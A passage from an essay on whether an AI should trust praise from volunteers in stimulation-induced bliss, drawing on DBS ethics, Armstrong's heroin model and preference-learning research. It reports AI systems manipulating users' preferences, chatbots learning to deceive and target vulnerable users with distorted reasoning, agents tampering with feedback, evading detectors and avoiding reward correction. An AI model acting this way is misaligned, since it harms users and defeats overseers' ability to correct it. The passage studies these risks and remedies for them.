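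Her memory will fade too. After a year, she may remember that she called the bliss the best thing that ever happened to her, but not how it felt. Craving and contrast probably weaken with time while forgetting gets worse, so no single day is ideal for asking her, and the AI should ask after a day, a week, a month and six months. If her enthusiasm falls quickly and then holds steady, the steady opinion is probably more reliable than the early one. If it is still falling after a year, she may just be forgetting.

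### The man who chose to be manic

A Dutch patient had to judge a manic state during which doctors would not have accepted his judgement. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a man of 62 with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he began deep brain stimulation, the treatment made him manic. He became chaotic and grandiose and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He was no longer competent to make decisions. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight, but he could hardly move and had to stay in bed. No setting in between relieved the mania and still let him move adequately.

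He could therefore live in a nursing home, lucid and bedridden, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but reasonably mobile. His doctors considered him competent when he was not under stimulation, and he chose the ward in that state. They had him legally committed, as he wished. A later account, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017), describes the choice as one between a lower and a higher setting. As his disease progressed, the range of settings that let him move enough without disinhibiting him had shrunk to nothing.

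He had lived in both conditions and chose with a clear mind, which brings him close to Mill's ideal judge. His choice shows that a state can be worth choosing even if people in it judge badly. It doesn't show that mania is good, because he seems to have accepted the mania so that he could move. If a volunteer tried the bliss, left it, and then chose it again, knowing that she might never judge it soundly from inside, her choice would be better evidence than her praise.

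Yet the man was not a neutral judge when he was lucid. He lay in bed unable to move, so he had a strong reason to want any alternative, and he may have given too little weight to the chaos and the debts. A volunteer who chooses bliss during a bad month at home could make the same mistake.

Schermer writes in *Ethical issues in deep brain stimulation* (2011) that such stark choices seem to be rare. Doctors can often restore a patient's competence by adjusting or stopping the stimulation, then let the patient decide what to do next. But she mentions manic patients who refuse any adjustment because they don't realise that their mental state is disturbed. She thinks doctors may overrule an incompetent patient who is doing severe harm to himself or others, provided that the intervention is proportionate and nothing milder would work. A contented volunteer who refuses to leave the bliss may be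 doing no obvious harm, so this rule would rarely justify removing her from it.

### Whether approval before or after makes a change one's own

The Dutch patient approved of the manic state before he went back into it, whereas Denys's patient approved of her happiness while she felt it. Philosophers disagree about which kind of approval makes a psychological change a person's own. Merkel and colleagues (2007) argue in *Intervening in the Brain* that a change of personality is authentic only if the person approves of it in advance.

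In her discussion of Denys's patient, Schermer takes the opposite side. She draws on DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, and on Bublitz and Merkel (2009), in *Autonomy and Authenticity of Enhanced Personality Traits*. On the view she finds in their work, the later judgement has authority, provided that the person knows how she changed and accepts it. (Reinhard Merkel, who led the 2007 group, is also the co-author of the 2009 article, so he appears on both sides.)

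Requiring approval in advance protects people from changes that would themselves cause people to approve of them. A man who is secretly given a drug that makes him love obedience will be pleased with the result, but he never agreed to it. However, the rule would also exclude some changes that people welcome but did not foresee. DeGrazia mentions patients who said they felt fully like themselves only while taking Prozac. They might not have been able to approve of that feeling before they had it.

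DeGrazia sees nothing wrong with changing even a central trait if the person autonomously consents, and he finds the idea of a fixed "true self" implausible. But he has doubts about changes so extreme that they cut someone off from reality. Few people, he says, would think a pleasant life better for them if it depended on systematically misinterpreting the world. This objection applies more to the experience machine than to an electrode, because using an electrode doesn't involve deception.

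Approval given after the state has the same weakness as a judgement made during it. The volunteers can easily meet the requirement to know and accept how they changed, but they might accept it because of the stimulation.

The two sides also overlook that people mean different things when they approve. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, separates theories about what has changed from theories about how the change came about. Suppose a scientist consents to bliss and then loses all interest in science. Her consent may be enough under the second kind of theory, but under the first she may have lost something essential to who she was.

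Pugh also draws on interviews with patients to argue that it isn't enough to ask whether they like a change. Some felt that treatment had altered them and welcomed the change because it restored who they had been before their illness. Others disliked a change but still thought it reflected who they were. The AI would learn more from a volunteer's reasons for approving than from the approval itself.

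This dispute bears on whose opinion the AI should consult, but it can't settle whether bliss is good, because even a change that is entirely a person's own can be bad for her. Schermer gives priority to later approval but says it would be reassuring to have approval both before and after, or with the stimulator both on and off. Before they entered the bliss, the volunteers approved only of trying it.

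### Five ways to settle a conflict between on and off

Meier and D'Sa consider what doctors should do when a patient is competent whether her stimulator is on or off, but makes different decisions in each state. Their hypothetical patient, Ruth, has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and develops bowel cancer. She can have a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place or a harder one that may remove it. When the stimulator is on, her mood is low and the harder operation seems too much to bear, but when the stimulator is off, she feels able to face it. She understands the facts equally well in both states.

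They propose that doctors routinely offer to ask such patients twice, once in each condition, and describe five ways to handle a conflict between the two answers.

| Decision to follow | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The one made in the patient's usual condition | It fits the way she lives, so she will probably still accept it later | Her usual condition may change |
| The latest | She has had the most time to think | She may have spent very little time in the condition in which she made it |
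| The earliest | It will often come from her usual condition | She has had the least time to think |
| The one she makes after hearing her own reasons from the other condition | It gives the most detailed picture of her views | It is slow and may not end the conflict |
| A redesigned treatment that she accepts in both conditions | It removes the conflict | There may be no such treatment, or it may leave her with too little choice |

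The fourth method is the most thorough. The doctor records the patient's decision and her exact reasons, switches the stimulator to the other condition, waits for the change to take effect, and asks her again. After she answers, she hears her earlier reasons and says whether they change her mind. But she has then judged only the reasons she gave in the first condition. For a fair comparison, the doctor would have to switch the stimulator back and ask her to respond to her second set of reasons too.

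Meier and D'Sa conclude that if Ruth still disagrees with herself, she has no neutral viewpoint from which to decide, because the stimulator is always either on or off. Her doctor could try to judge which decision better fits her life story, but few doctors know a patient that well, and patients often can't tell which of their thoughts the stimulation has influenced. Meier and D'Sa also don't assume that the real Ruth is the one with the stimulator off, because over the years a device can become part of who someone is. They do not say which of the five methods is best.

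One condition may be more reliable than the other even though there is no neutral viewpoint from which to judge them. Nobody can compare being drunk and being sober from a third state, but we know from accidents and reaction times that sober people are better judges of whether they can drive. Tests that don't depend on Ruth's opinion of her treatment could similarly show that she reasons worse in one condition. If the tests found no difference, the choice between her two decisions would depend on her values, and further testing of her reasoning might not help.

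### Permanent bliss and a reversible trial

These methods mostly fail for permanent bliss because nobody leaves it, and the choice of rule largely determines the answer. If the AI follows people's latest decision, it favours bliss whenever the volunteers praise it. If it follows the decision they make in their usual condition, the result is the same once they have been inside long enough for bliss to become that condition. If it follows their earliest decision, it ignores any later change of mind by people who opposed bliss.

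The fourth method still works in one direction. The engineers could record a volunteer's doubts before she enters the bliss and play them back to her while she is in it. Suppose she had worried that she would lose touch with her sister. The reply "I still ring her every Sunday" would answer that worry, and the AI could check it, whereas "I had no idea how good this would be" would not answer it. But she can never listen to her reply from outside the bliss and decide whether it satisfies her.

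A reversible trial would supply the missing judgement from after the state. Volunteers would agree to enter for perhaps a month and then come out for at least six. Before entering, they would write down what they expected and what they would count as a serious loss. Other volunteers would wait at home and answer the same questions, so that the AI could see how much people's opinions drift without the bliss. Those who came out should know that they may return later, so that they don't belittle the bliss to console themselves for losing it. They should not be able to return immediately, while they may still crave it.

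"It was as good as I said, but I don't want to go back" would be a particularly useful report, because craving can't explain it. If a volunteer does want to go back months later, the AI should ask what she would give up. It has more reason to trust her if she can describe what she would lose and still feels drawn to it.

Some volunteers will probably ask to stay when the month ends. If the engineers let them, only the less enthusiastic will come out, and their opinions will make bliss look worse than it should. If the engineers refuse, they override what a person wants now because of what she agreed to earlier. Meier and D'Sa hold that doctors may not insist on changing a competent patient's settings, even to check her decision. The trial could avoid some of this difficulty if the volunteers agreed beforehand to a device that stops by itself after a month, because the engineers would then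 only have to decline requests to restart it.

Judgements made after the state are valuable only if people's judgement recovers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90 per cent of people endorse a good state and 30 per cent endorse a bad one. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the bliss permanently changes people so that 90 per cent endorse it whether or not it was good. If ten people leave the state and all endorse it, the likelihood ratio is about five, and further unanimous endorsements could not raise it. If the chance of permanent change were only 1 per cent, the ratio for ten people would be about 100.

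A short trial is better evidence in that the volunteers are more likely to recover their old judgement after a week of stimulation than after ten years. Meier and D'Sa say that most effects stop soon after the current does, but that scarring is permanent and very long stimulation might cause other changes that doctors cannot fully reverse. But a short trial shows little about what ten years would do to the volunteers' lives, because a friendship can survive a month of neglect and an employer may keep a job open that long.

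People in a trial also know that it will end. Nozick allowed that a temporary spell on the machine might teach someone something or give acceptable pleasure "in limited doses", but he thought spending the rest of one's life there was quite different. A volunteer could consistently say that her month was wonderful and well worth having, and that a lifetime of it would be a waste. The AI would have to ask her about the month and the lifetime separately.

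The engineers could lengthen the trials in steps, from a week to a month to a year, and continue only if people still endorsed the bliss months after leaving and had regained their old interests. No number of steps would test bliss that never ends, but bliss could last most of a life without being permanent. Following Meier and D'Sa's fifth method, the engineers could redesign the offer so that the bliss stops for four weeks every two years. Nozick's machine also stops every two years, but only for ten minutes or ten hours. Anyone who still wanted the bliss at the end of the four weeks could go back. A committed hedonist would lose about 4 per cent of the time in bliss and suffer whatever distress the breaks caused, but everyone would have a regular chance to leave.

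## What a preference-learning AI does with the reports

A trial with regular breaks would give the AI better reports, but the AI would still have to infer what people value from them and then act on the answer. An AI that could predict exactly how people behave in bliss might decide to put everyone there, including people who had asked it not to, which would be a worse mistake than believing ten people too readily.

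### The heroin model

Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Heroin model* describes a tiny imaginary world in which an AI makes this mistake. The AI can either force heroin on a woman or leave her alone. She then seeks out heroin strongly or mildly, avoids it strongly or mildly, or shows no interest. Her behaviour matters almost entirely because it reveals her preferences.

The AI considers simple preferences, such as a strong liking for heroin or a mild dislike of it. For someone with the strong liking, being forced to take heroin is worth 2 and being left alone is worth −2. For someone with the mild dislike, the values are −1 and 1.

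It also considers compound preferences, which depend on what the AI does. For example, she might strongly want heroin if the AI has forced it on her, but mildly prefer to avoid it if the AI hasn't. Forcing it on her then scores 2, because she gets something she strongly wants, and leaving her alone scores 1, because she avoids something she mildly dislikes. With five possible attitudes in each situation, there are 25 possible preferences, of which 20 are compound.

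Finally, the AI assumes that she is rational, so that her behaviour always matches her preferences.

At first the AI doesn't know how people behave around heroin, but it has a rough idea that they think it is bad. It gives a 45 per cent chance to strong dislike, 45 per cent to mild dislike and 10 per cent to everything else. Even if that last 10 per cent all went to strong liking, the value of forcing heroin on her would be only

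0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15.

Leaving her alone would be worth 1.15, so the AI leaves her alone.

The AI then learns that people who have had heroin forced on them desperately seek more, and that people who haven't mildly avoid it. Only the compound preference described above, out of the 25, would make a rational person behave in both ways. The AI now calculates that force is worth 2 and leaving her alone is worth 1, so it forces heroin on her.

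The AI's predictions have improved, but its behaviour has become much worse because it wrongly assumed that she still acts on her own preferences after the injection. Armstrong corrects this by assuming that forced heroin makes people seek more of it, whatever they preferred before. Her desperate seeking is then no evidence of her preferences, and the AI learns about them only from her mild avoidance. If the AI had spread its remaining 10 per cent of probability evenly over the other 23 preferences, it would now be about 96 per cent sure that she simply has a mild dislike of heroin. It would then value forcing heroin on her at about −0.95.

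But the AI can't discover this correction by watching people, because both assumptions predict the same behaviour.

An AI that made the same mistake about bliss would learn that people in it love it, while people outside mildly prefer to stay out. It would score bliss at 2 and ordinary life at 1. The ten volunteers agreed to a trial, but consent isn't part of this calculation, so the AI would reach the same answer for someone who had refused.

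### Whether behaviour can show which branch is better

A reader objected in the comments that the AI can't infer from the woman's behaviour that force is worth 2. Suppose we subtract 1,000 from the value of everything that happens after the AI forces heroin on her. She would seek the drug just as desperately, because she has lost the 1,000 whatever she does next. She also never chooses whether the AI uses force, so the AI can't learn from her choices whether she prefers being forced or being left alone. With the 1,000 subtracted, the AI would leave her alone. Its decision therefore depends on its initial beliefs, not on anything it has learned about her.

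The reader also suggested that the woman's behaviour could settle whether one branch is better. If she were rational and could influence which branch she ended up in, she would try to reach the better one. If she made no effort either way, the AI should treat the branches as equally good and would have no reason to interfere.

Armstrong agreed that the AI must put different preferences on a common scale before it compares them, and he wondered whether the same method might work for the two branches. He said he had first thought of the model in terms of reward signals, with the AI judging a reward's size by how hard people work for it. On that view, if people seek heroin desperately, that is a sign that it is very rewarding. The reader asked why it wasn't a sign that being without heroin had become very unpleasant, and Armstrong conceded the point. A dose that lifts her from −2 to 0 is worth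 as much effort as one that lifts her from 0 to 2.

The objection shows that the model doesn't prove the AI would force heroin on her. A real AI might still do so, because any AI that has to choose needs some way to compare the branches, and the intensity of people's desires is an obvious one.

When applied to bliss, the reader's test favours judgements people make before they enter, because only someone still outside can choose between the two lives. But the test assumes that the person choosing knows what both lives are like, and people outside have never felt the bliss.

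Armstrong also described how, once the woman depends on heroin, the AI could name a set of preferences and promise her a dose if she says they are her true ones. If it still assumed that she was rational and that one dose mattered little in the long run, it could get her to confirm any preferences it chose. The reader doubted that this argument would hold if stated precisely. Even so, an AI that controlled the volunteers' stimulators should never make the current depend on their answers.

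### Telling values apart from mistakes

The heroin model is one case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which contains what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her reasoning and all her errors. Her behaviour π is then

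π = p(R).

The AI sees only the behaviour π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Any reward function can fit, because there is always some planner that turns it into π. As in the corrupt-reward theorems, an AI that can't rule anything out may do very badly whatever it chooses.

Scientists often handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they show that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. The table applies three of them to a volunteer who praises bliss.

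| How she plans | What she values | Why she praises bliss |
|---|---|---|
| She behaves this way whatever she values | Nothing | She would have said it anyway |
| She always does what is most rewarding at that moment | Doing exactly what she does | She values saying it |
| She always does what is least rewarding at that moment | Doing anything else | She hates saying it |

Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible explanation needs much more, because it also has to specify her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a reasonable account from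 its exact opposite, in which both her values and her planning are reversed.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever favour one over the other, but we can use either to make predictions. For an AI that acts on people's preferences, the difference matters a great deal, because it should offer bliss to others like the volunteer if she values it, but has no such reason if she would have praised anything.

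People can judge what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what counts as a reasonable preference or plan, and that an AI needs such assumptions too. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

One approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. For example, suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits either goal, but the steps in her reasoning would show which one she had, provided we knew what each step meant. For the volunteers, evidence that the current acts mainly on wanting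 would suggest that craving produces the praise. The AI would still have to assume that liking is a better guide than wanting to what is good for a person.

### Serving preferences that the AI can change

The model in which an AI could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist also explains how an ordinary training method can reward an AI for changing people. According to Carroll and colleagues, developers usually write down a single fixed reward function. But the feedback comes from people as they are at the time, so a recommender system that learns from clicks is really maximising

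Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t, sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ is the AI's action. If today's action changes tomorrow's θ, the AI can raise the total by making the person easier to please. Nobody has to intend this. The sum goes up in the same way whether the person's life gets better or her standards change.

Suppose a man rates his ordinary days at 6. He dislikes the idea of bliss and would rate the day the AI put him into it at −50, but he would rate every later day at 9. The first day scores 56 points lower than an ordinary day, and each later day scores 3 points higher. An AI that plans at least 20 days ahead will put him into bliss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of standards and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average score after the change is higher than the AI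 could ever get without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait briefly raises a user's interest and then damages their trust, so an AI that plans only one step ahead will keep using it, while one that plans further ahead will stop.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards an AI could use when preferences change. The table applies them to the man who dislikes the idea of bliss.

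| Standard | How the AI judges | What it does with the man |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day by his standards on that day | Puts him in bliss if it plans 20 days ahead |
| Final reward | Everything by his standards at the end | Puts him in bliss even for a short period |
| Initial reward | Everything by his standards at the start | Leaves him out, but would keep him in if he started there |
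| Natural shifts | By the standards he would have had without the AI | Leaves him out unless he would have come to want bliss anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | By his standards each day, but without altering how they develop | Leaves him out, because bliss would alter them |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step | Leaves him out, but would take in someone who liked the first day |
| Privileged reward | By one set of standards chosen as correct | Depends on who chooses, and what |
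| ParetoUD | Acts only if every set of standards he could come to have rates the result at least as good as doing nothing | Leaves him out, because his present standards object |

They found that every standard either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. Judging by someone's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, or even lead the AI to change the person, though it seems safe. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he becomes one he will hate it. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

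The heroin objection shows an advantage of ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. To add up the man's scores of −50 and 9, the AI has to assume that a point means the same before the bliss as during it, and his behaviour may not show this. ParetoUD needs no such assumption, because the AI only has to compare its plan with doing nothing by each set of standards. But it must reject any plan that is worse than doing nothing by even one set, so in many cases it cannot act. Carroll and colleagues think we will have to choose between this caution and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

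### Believing praise and producing it

An AI might offer people bliss because it believes the volunteers too readily, or because it is trying to get more praise. The two could look the same for a long time. An AI that has trusted the reports too much should change its mind if it learns that the stimulation forces people to give them, but one that maximises praise has no reason to change course. It would just as readily give people a drug that made them say "wonderful" while they felt nothing.

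We could distinguish an AI that believes bliss is good from one that only pursues praise by looking at what it does for someone whose opinion it will never hear. The first should offer her bliss too, while the second gains nothing by doing so.

The AI in the heroin model shares features with both groups. It treats the woman's preferences as a fixed fact and does not aim to change them, but it behaves like a manipulator because its estimate of her preferences already includes what she will want after the injection. Correcting its assumption about her rationality would stop this behaviour, whereas an AI that maximises praise needs a different goal.

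Some AIs would seek the praise directly. *REALab* (2020) describes an automated assistant that makes its users dependent on addictive games. The users' preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so they rate the assistant more highly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* uses the term "preference laundering" for a related risk, that a system gradually builds its own aims into its users' preferences.

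An AI can also have a reason to override someone's preferences even if it thinks the new ones are almost certainly not her real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with an AI that can give a person any new desires it likes, by drugs or brain surgery, for instance. Let ε be the chance it gives to the idea that her altered desires are what she really values in that condition. Overriding her is then worth

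ε × (her new life by the new desires) + (1 − ε) × (her new life by the old ones).

Suppose her ordinary life is worth 0.3. The AI finds a new desire that is so easy to satisfy that her new life would score 1 by it, though only 0.28 by her old desires. At ε = 5 per cent, overriding her has an expected value of about 0.316, so the AI would go ahead even though it was 95 per cent sure of making her slightly worse off. Because the AI chooses the new desire, it can look for one that raises the expected value of overriding her above 0.3.

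The AI gains even more reliably from overriding her if she often fails to get what she wants, because it could then make her pursue her own original goals perfectly. This would serve her preferences but take away her control over her life.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Researchers have seen something like this in chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks and push users to try it.

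This is close to an AI that offers bliss because of the praise that follows. But other language models played the users, and the researchers had written the good experience into the simulation, which they admit was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can produce this strategy when it is rewarded, but gives little evidence of how often real people would reward it.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, and only some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognise and encourage these users even when they made up just 2 per cent of the total, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An AI looking for praise might likewise offer bliss mainly to the people most likely to praise it. Their reports would then be even less typical of what other people would say.

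Williams and colleagues had trouble stopping this. Adding safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbots' scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked somewhat better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the chatbots write out their reasoning, it was often a distorted justification for whatever had earned high ratings. So asking an AI why it recommends bliss might not reveal whether it does so because it treats the volunteers' reports as accurate or because the recommendation earns high ratings.

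In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, a heart that real users can attach to a reply, and tested each version on at least a million prompts. The version trained hardest for hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. "Bye" also appeared in 2.8 per cent of its replies, up from 0.72 per cent before. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot had started ending conversations early.

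The chatbot in Han and colleagues' study seems to have found replies that attract hearts, much as the racing boat found a way to collect points. The study doesn't show that the chatbot changed what anyone valued. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the 28 per cent increase came from a very small share of replies. The problem would be more serious with the volunteers, because the AI could change the people who give the feedback.

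### Judging by earlier preferences

A simple remedy is to judge bliss by the preferences people had before they entered it. Everitt and colleagues examined a similar idea in their 2021 paper, using the agent that should collect diamonds and not rocks. In this version the agent is mistakenly rewarded for rocks at first, and a user will correct the reward if the agent walks past. If the agent judges the future by its present reward and foresees the correction, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its reward will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects the reward and the agent collects diamonds.

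An AI that protected people's earlier opinions of bliss in the first of these ways might stop them from hearing about it, in case they changed their minds. Even without that, the remedy has a serious drawback, because if bliss is good and people can only find this out by trying it, the AI will never count what they find out. Under the same rule, it would have discounted the report of the woman who learned to read at fifty.

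### Asking about actions the AI did not take

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues developed, makes it harder for an action to improve its own rating. The AI chooses one action to carry out and, separately, one to ask about, and it learns only from the answer to the question. Suppose that people really approve of bliss at 4 and of a visit from a friend at 6, and that bliss adds 5 to every rating they give. An ordinary learner tries each option and asks about the one it has just tried. It hears 9 for bliss and 6 for the visit, so it chooses bliss. If a decoupled learner carries out bliss with probability p, the average ratings it hears are

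bliss: 4 + 5p
visit: 6 + 5p

The visit stays 2 points ahead whatever p is.

Decoupling worked well in a simulated world where agents collected apples and could tamper with the blocks that stored their feedback. A standard agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes, while the best decoupled agent did so in 6 per cent, the same rate as an agent that received the true rewards. A detector that punished tampering did not work, because the agent learned to evade it.

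But if bliss raises only people's ratings of bliss, the average for the visit stays at 6, and bliss gets a higher average once p is above 0.4. An AI that rarely tried bliss would still learn to prefer the visit, while one that tried it half the time would learn to use it more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method could still work despite this kind of corruption if the AI seldom takes the actions that cause it. Using bliss seldom wouldn't help if its effect were permanent, because a single use would affect every later rating the person gives.

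The method also requires people to judge actions that the AI hasn't taken. Uesato and colleagues assume that people can do this accurately, but those who have never felt the bliss probably can't accurately judge an action that would induce it.

### Giving no credit for changes the AI causes

The AI could instead try to satisfy the preferences people would have had if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a counterfactual reward function. An AI that converted people to bliss would gain nothing from their new enthusiasm, because they wouldn't have had it under the harmless policy.

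However, the ten volunteers went into the bliss because engineers had developed it, while the AI had been holding back. They would have praised the bliss even if the AI had done nothing, so this remedy does not discount their reports. It removes the AI's reason to produce more praise, but does not stop the AI from believing too much of the praise it already has.

Counting only the opinions people would have formed without the AI can discard good evidence. If the AI ran a careful trial and people still wanted the bliss six months after leaving it, their opinion might not count, because they would never have formed it without the AI. The AI also has to predict what people would have thought without it, which is hard if their opinions depend on an experience nobody would have had.

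### Modelling how reliable the reports are

An AI that estimates how reliable each report is directly addresses the problem of trusting reports too much. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the AI tries to satisfy people's real preferences and treats what they say only as evidence. If it knows that a source is unreliable, it has no reason to produce more reports from that source, because it would learn nothing from them.

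Everitt and colleagues point out that the AI never observes people's real preferences, so it can't learn from its data how closely the reports follow those preferences. The designer has to specify this. In the earlier calculation with ten satisfied volunteers, an AI that began at 100 to 1 against bliss would come to favour it if the designer lowered the assumed chance of forced praise from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But if the designer is too suspicious of reports, the AI may ignore people who are trying to correct it.

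The out-of-tune piano and the mild nausea would help the designer choose, but someone still has to decide which answers count as mistakes. Discarding "hot" choices requires the same kind of decision.

The engineers could also try to make the reports more reliable before the AI sees them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways to bring people's answers closer to what a learning algorithm assumes about them: showing them information they would not normally see, training them to answer in a certain way, and changing the question. Each method worked for at least one of the assumptions tested, and none was meant to change what people valued. Before inducing the bliss, the engineers could similarly teach volunteers to report pleasure, craving and endorsement separately. But the training might stop working during the stimulation, and if it taught people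 what to say about bliss, it would be another influence on the reports.

The AI could combine these remedies by estimating the reliability of the reports it has and taking no credit for those it causes. Everitt and colleagues also suggest designing agents that don't resist when people replace their learning process. People could then change the method if it gave the reports too much or too little weight. The people who can change it should include some who have never experienced induced bliss, since the volunteers might alter the method to make the AI believe them.
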